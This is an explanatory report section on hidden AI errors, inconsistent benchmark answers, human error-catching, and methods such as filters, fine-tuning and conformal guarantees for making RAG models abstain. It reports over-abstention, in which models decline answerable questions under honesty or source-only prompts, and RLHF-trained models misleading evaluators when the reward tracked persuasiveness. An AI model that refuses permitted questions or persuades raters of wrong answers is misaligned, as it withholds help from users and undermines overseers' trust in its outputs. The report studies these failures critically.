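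The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF hides errors, but better evidence of what can happen when the reward depends on persuasiveness and can't depend on truth. Real raters sometimes can't judge truth either, because a question is too hard for them or they have no time to check. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

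### The same score with different answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the share of right answers to question $i$, the change in overall accuracy is the average of $\Delta_i$, in which gains and losses cancel. The researchers therefore also calculated what they call instability,

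$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|,$$

which counts a gain and a loss of the same size equally. A third measure is the average loss on the 10% of questions that suffered most. From both of these they subtracted the amount that random variation between runs would produce. The table shows percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss, worst 10% of questions |
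|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's accuracy barely changed because losses on some questions, worth about 2.7 points overall, cancelled roughly equal gains on others. Someone who compared only the overall scores would conclude that the added text had no effect.

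The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, so testers can't make one list of fragile questions for all models. A model's answers changed somewhat more on questions it had already answered inconsistently, but the inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse.

Reasoning made the answers more stable. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its average loss on the worst-affected questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. But models that reason at length can lose more accuracy if added text cuts their reasoning short. This may be why gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on graduate-level science questions in the Shakespeare experiment, but only about two in this one, where it used its lowest reasoning setting.

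Replacing a model can have the same effect as adding text. If an update corrects five wrong answers and makes five correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same, but people who had learned to trust the model on the second five may not check them.

### Why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare

Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as checking X-rays of luggage, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Automation researchers describe a related problem called complacency, in which operators watch a machine less closely after it has worked well for a long time.

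Some of this decline is reasonable, because the best threshold for rejecting an answer rises with the AI's accuracy. The table describes an ideal reader who always uses the best threshold, considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and is fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones (a $d'$ of 1.5).

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 questions | Right answers rejected, per 100 questions |
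|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 70% | 57% | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 24% | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 96% | 9% | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, this reader accepts slightly more wrong answers, because her growing trust outweighs the drop in errors. She still makes fewer mistakes in total, since she rejects far fewer right answers. Above 70%, hidden failures fall too, even though she eventually catches almost no errors.

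Real readers may do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that their ability to spot errors stays the same. Someone who rarely sees an error gets little practice at spotting one and little reward for looking. If checking takes one minute per answer, users of System A spend 16 minutes for each error they catch, and users of System C spend about four hours. The experiments on catching AI errors did not compare frequent errors with rare ones, so they can't show how quickly attention fades.

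### When an accepted error becomes a source

When an AI declines to answer, there is no claim to repeat, and people are unlikely to pass on an error they have caught. If they believe the error, they can repeat it in a report, a web page or their next question to the AI. For example, if a blogger copies the wrong opening date for the museum, 1987, from an AI summary, a later search may retrieve the blog and present it as further evidence for that date.

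The same thing can happen within a conversation or a chain of agents. *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts* warns that software may feed a model's output back to it as context. An error in that output can mislead the model just as a false document can.

A visible failure may even become hidden within a single response, because each new token depends on the text before it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models with a stronger one, token by token. After a made-up statement, a model's own uncertainty settled within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model remained erratic for up to 23 times as long. Those erratic stretches contained nearly four times as many fabrications, yet semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, raised about 30% fewer warnings there. Larger models started their responses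 with better knowledge but deteriorated faster as they wrote. The study names model sizes only from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so its broad claim that bigger models are less reliable needs testing on the largest ones.

Small error rates add up when one piece of work depends on many answers. If users accept all of System C's right answers, 3.7% of the answers they accept are wrong. A report that relies on 20 accepted answers has a 52% chance of containing at least one error, if the errors are independent. For System A, the chance is 75%.

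### When higher accuracy still reduces harm

System C shows that hidden failures can fall even as users become worse at catching them. B may also do less harm than A, despite having more hidden failures. Suppose that people answer a question themselves whenever the AI abstains or they catch an error, and that they get a share $u$ of those questions wrong. Per 100 questions, they end up with

$$5+25u \text{ wrong answers using A}, \qquad 12.8+5.2u \text{ using B}.$$

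B leaves them with fewer wrong answers if $u$ is above 39%. Someone with no other good source may just make a worse guess when A abstains.

The comparison changes if people can leave a question open without losing anything. Suppose a right answer then gains one point and a hidden error loses $k$ points. A does better than B when $70-5k > 82-12.8k$, or when $k$ is above about 1.5. For an accepted error about the dose of a medicine, $k$ would probably be well above that, but for one about a film it might not be. C does better than both at any value of $k$.

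To choose between an old system and a new one, an organisation would need to run both on its users' real questions and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. It should also ask each question several times. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of 12 models for automating medical assessment, found that several did perfectly in one run and failed outright in another. Comparing the systems question by question would reveal new errors even if the average score stayed the same.

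The organisation would also have to measure how many errors its users catch. Ratings are a poor substitute, since approval rose in the RLHF experiment without a matching rise in accuracy. Auditors could instead check a random sample of the answers that people acted on, or plant known errors and count how many go unnoticed. The planted errors would have to be as rare and subtle as real ones, because frequent or obvious errors would make users look more vigilant than they are. It would also help to know what people do after an abstention, how much harm a hidden error does, and how much more people use the better system. If people asked C 40% more questions than they asked A because C was more accurate, the total number of hidden failures would rise slightly, even though each answer would be less likely to be one.

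Measuring rare failures takes a large sample. Auditors would have to check about 3,300 questions for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A's 5% rate of hidden failures and C's 3.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

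## What gets a model to say that its sources do not settle the question?

Telling a model to express uncertainty honestly makes it decline to answer more often, including on some questions whose answers are in its documents. A separate filter that withholds doubtful answers gives developers more control over this trade-off. In one study, a model fine-tuned on examples of "I don't know" gave more wrong answers than before. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on benchmarks, so the effect on users' decisions is unknown.

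### A filter outside the model

In a method called selective generation, Joren and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and added a filter. A small statistical model estimates each answer's risk of error, based on the answering model's self-rated confidence and a second model's judgement of whether the documents are sufficient to answer the question. If the risk is too high, the software withholds the answer.

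Suppose someone asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum. When prompted, Gemini 1.5 Pro gives its two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the software keeps the likelier one, say 1987 at 80%. A rater model called FLAMe checks the documents in pieces of up to 1,600 tokens and labels them "sufficient" if any piece is enough to answer the question. A passage that gives both 1986 and 1987 doesn't settle the question, so the label is "insufficient".

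Logistic regression then combines the two signals. With invented weights, the chance that the answer is right might be

$$\Pr(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-3+4c+1.2s)}},$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient documents and 0 otherwise. Here the result is 55%, so a filter with a 70% cutoff withholds the answer. With sufficient documents it would be 80%, and the user would see "1987". An answer at 99% confidence would pass even with insufficient documents, at 72%. The researchers wanted this flexibility because models often answer correctly from insufficient documents.

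The filter offers little protection against false documents. A travel blog that gives only the wrong year, 1987, counts as sufficient, which makes the wrong answer more likely to pass. Reading in pieces can also hide a contradiction, because a piece that gives 1986 and another that gives 1987 each look sufficient on their own.

Filtering answers by both the sufficiency label and self-rated confidence, rather than by confidence alone, raised the share of given answers that were right by 2 to 10%. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotPotQA at the strictest settings, and exceeded 5% for Gemini on the same questions when it answered about 70% of them.

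For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its self-rated confidence already accounted for most of the errors the filter could predict. The label was also less informative on Musique, where Gemma's accuracy was 23% with sufficient documents and 10% with insufficient ones, compared with 64% and 38% on HotPotQA.

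### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The same researchers also tried to build abstention into the model itself. They fine-tuned Mistral 3 7B on 2,000 questions in three ways, two of which replaced the answers to 400 questions with "I don't know":

| Mistral on Musique, with documents | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Trained on the original answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
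| "I don't know" for 400 random questions | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient documents | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The mix of examples may explain the failure. If about 55% of the training questions had insufficient documents, as in the test set, that is about 1,100 questions, and even in the last row about 700 of them came with an ordinary answer. The model would have been trained to answer without enough support more often than to decline. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most right answers, which favours guessing.

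Training on the "I don't know" examples made Mistral decline to answer slightly more often than training on the original answers did, but it also lowered the share of right answers by about eight percentage points. On HotPotQA, wrong answers rose from 44.2% before fine-tuning to 57.6% with the random examples and 56.8% with the others.

### Training stated confidence on noisy documents

A model can also answer every question but state a lower confidence percentage when its documents are poor. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to do this, using about 2,000 examples with deliberately false, incomplete or irrelevant passages. The model first judges whether each passage answers the question and whether the passages agree. It ignores irrelevant passages, and if the passages conflict or don't help, it answers from memory. The researchers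 trained on responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and its confidence best matched whether its answer was correct.

These are averages over the four models and four sets of questions:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Full training, with judgements of the passages | 0.296 | 0.73 |

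Stating the rules in the prompt gave about half the improvement in calibration but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Training on the confidence figures alone barely helped, so the models seem to have needed practice judging passages.

The full training caused little loss of useful answers, since average accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models. But an ECE of 0.296 is still poor, and the training requires access to a model's weights. The rule for conflicting documents also doesn't suit every use. When two company records give different prices for the same item, the model's memory is unlikely to show which is right, and telling the user that the records conflict would be more helpful.

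### Instructions to be honest

Changing the prompt takes much less work. In *I Don't Know*, Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 multiple-choice questions that included "I don't know" as an option. One prompt added a request to be honest about certainty. Another also gave the model a certainty score based on how similar the question and the document were.

With the second prompt, GPT-4.1's confident answers fell from 22 to 12 of 30 when the documents were relevant, and from 19 to 6 when they were incomplete. The larger fall with incomplete documents is encouraging, but some of the ten confident answers lost with relevant documents may have been useful, because the researchers wrote those documents to contain a full answer.

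It is hard to say how many were useful. Only six of the 30 questions were factual, and two of those, including "What is the meaning of life?", had no answer. The rest asked about preferences, opinions and morals, where declining to answer is often reasonable.

The certainty score is also a doubtful guide because it measures how similar texts are, not the probability that an answer is right. It tends to be around 0.5 and reaches 1 only for identical texts. Telling a model that its certainty is 0.5 may therefore make it cautious even when the document settles the question. Across both models, "I don't know" answers rose from 106 with the ordinary prompt to 124 with the request for honesty and 149 with the score added.

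Models can abstain too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that models sometimes declined to answer even when their documents contained enough information. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that another benchmark's prompt, which told models to answer only from the supplied text, made them decline many answerable questions.

### Searching again instead of stopping

A system can also fetch more documents when it is in doubt. Thakur and colleagues tested the effect on 27 models that could search only older pages of the wiki for the video game Minecraft. Those pages contained the answers to 700 of the test questions, and the other 300 were about features added later.

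One question that could not be answered from the documents was how much protection copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that its documents listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Qwen3 32B claimed that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so gave 0 points, when the real figure is 4. The researchers call this error premise denial. The model treats an item's absence from the documents as proof that the item does not exist, which can look like caution.

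A single round of retrieval made models significantly more likely to abstain when they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 tests, each covering one model with its reasoning mode on or off. This is consistent with the fall in abstentions that Joren and colleagues found, because they counted abstentions only on questions that had answers. Allowing up to two more rounds of retrieval reduced correct abstentions in 30 of the 40 tests, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The additional related pages may have given the models more material for a plausible guess.

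### Choosing what to withhold

Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, built a system that retrieves more passages when its confidence in an answer is below 0.6, for up to three rounds. The table shows what would happen if it then withheld the answers still below 0.6, in tests of 200 questions each:

| Model and questions | Coverage | Accuracy, all answers | Selective accuracy | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
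| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 69.5% | 40.0% | 57.6% | 0 of 80 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 90.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% | 0 of 66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HotpotQA | 77.5% | 45.0% | 51.6% | 10 of 90 |

Withholding 61 of Claude's TriviaQA answers would remove 61 errors and no correct answers. This looks almost too good, and the scoring may partly explain it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording, so "Wichita, Kansas" was marked wrong where the key said "Wichita". Under the system's formula, an answer from Claude or Llama reaches a confidence of 0.6 only if three samples all agree. Wordy answers are less likely to repeat exactly or match the key, so their wording could give them both low confidence and a failing grade. Kamthan also adjusted the formula after seeing which signals worked, which probably makes the results look better than they should.

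The best cutoff depends on how much harm an error does. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a right answer gains one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and a withheld one scores zero, so an answer is worth giving when its probability $p$ of being right exceeds $k/(1+k)$.

Llama's low-confidence answers were right 22% of the time, so withholding them is better than giving them once $k$ exceeds about 0.3. But its high-confidence answers were right only 52% of the time, so once $k$ exceeds about 1.1, a system that can only sort answers into these two groups should withhold all of them. For a question about medicine, the developer would need a better model or a filter that can pick out a more reliable group of answers.

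A withheld answer rarely scores exactly zero, because the user may look elsewhere. If the user would then find the right answer with probability $u$, would otherwise act on a wrong one, and would spend effort worth $s$ points, the AI should answer when

$$p>u-\frac{s}{1+k}.$$

For a librarian who finds the right answer 95% of the time but loses half a point doing so, the cutoff is 70% when $k=1$ and 90% when $k=9$. Someone whose own guess would have only a 30% chance of being right should get answers that the librarian should not, so one cutoff can't suit both of them.

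These formulas need real probabilities, but a model's stated confidence often doesn't match how often it is right. A developer can instead run the system on a sample of users' questions, check the answers, and find the confidence level above which enough of them are right.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Conformal prediction uses checked examples to choose a cutoff with a mathematical guarantee. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, applied it to retrieved passages. Using questions whose source documents they knew, they set a retrieval-score cutoff that about 90% of the correct passages passed. The system then gave the language model only passages above the cutoff.

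The guarantee is that a correct passage has about a 90% chance of passing the cutoff. The paper also describes this as a 90% chance that a passage above the cutoff comes from the right source, but that doesn't follow. If 90 of 100 correct passages and 210 of 300 wrong ones pass, only 30% of the passages that pass are correct. The guarantee also doesn't cover the answer the model writes.

Even the narrower guarantee assumes that the checked examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they behave like random draws from the same pool. The retriever here returned only ten passages per question. If it missed the correct passage, that passage had no score, so the cutoff was based only on passages the retriever found.

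To spot such problems, the researchers measured how often at least one passage passed, which they expected to be about 90% of the time. The last two columns show the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged consistent:

| Question set | At least one passage passed | Consistent answers, no filter | Consistent answers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
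| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

On TAT-QA, the filter removed every passage for 39% of the questions, which probably explains much of the damage. When no passages remain, a system could say that it found no reliable source.

A guarantee can also fail when users start asking new kinds of questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested this on structured outputs such as JSON data, not on answers from documents. Methods that tried to keep errors below a target missed it in 14 of 16 transfers to new data. A monitor that withheld any output it could not certify never missed the target, and it still released 65% to 97% of outputs where the target was achievable. But the monitor needed feedback on whether its outputs were correct, including the withheld ones, so a person or program would have to check those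 too.

### Partial answers and real users

Most of these methods treat an answer as a single unit. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is needed, and whether a grade average is high enough. If the documents cover only the first two questions, the sufficient-context test labels them insufficient, and a filter may withhold two good answers along with a guess at the third. Ideally, the assistant would answer the first two and say that its documents don't cover the third.

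None of these studies measured whether the methods helped people make better decisions. Liu and colleagues included a human study, but it examined how easy the model's reasoning was to interpret. Di Scala and colleagues built a dashboard that lets users choose what happens when certainty is low, but say they have not yet validated it with users. The filters, fine-tuning and retrieval guarantees have been tested only on benchmarks. The earlier experiments on hedged wording had human participants, but the researchers either chose the hedges themselves or simulated matching them to the model's confidence.

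Tests with users matter because people who see a system withhold some answers may assume it has checked the rest. In Kamthan's test of Claude on TriviaQA, 59 of the 139 answers that passed the cutoff were still marked wrong.
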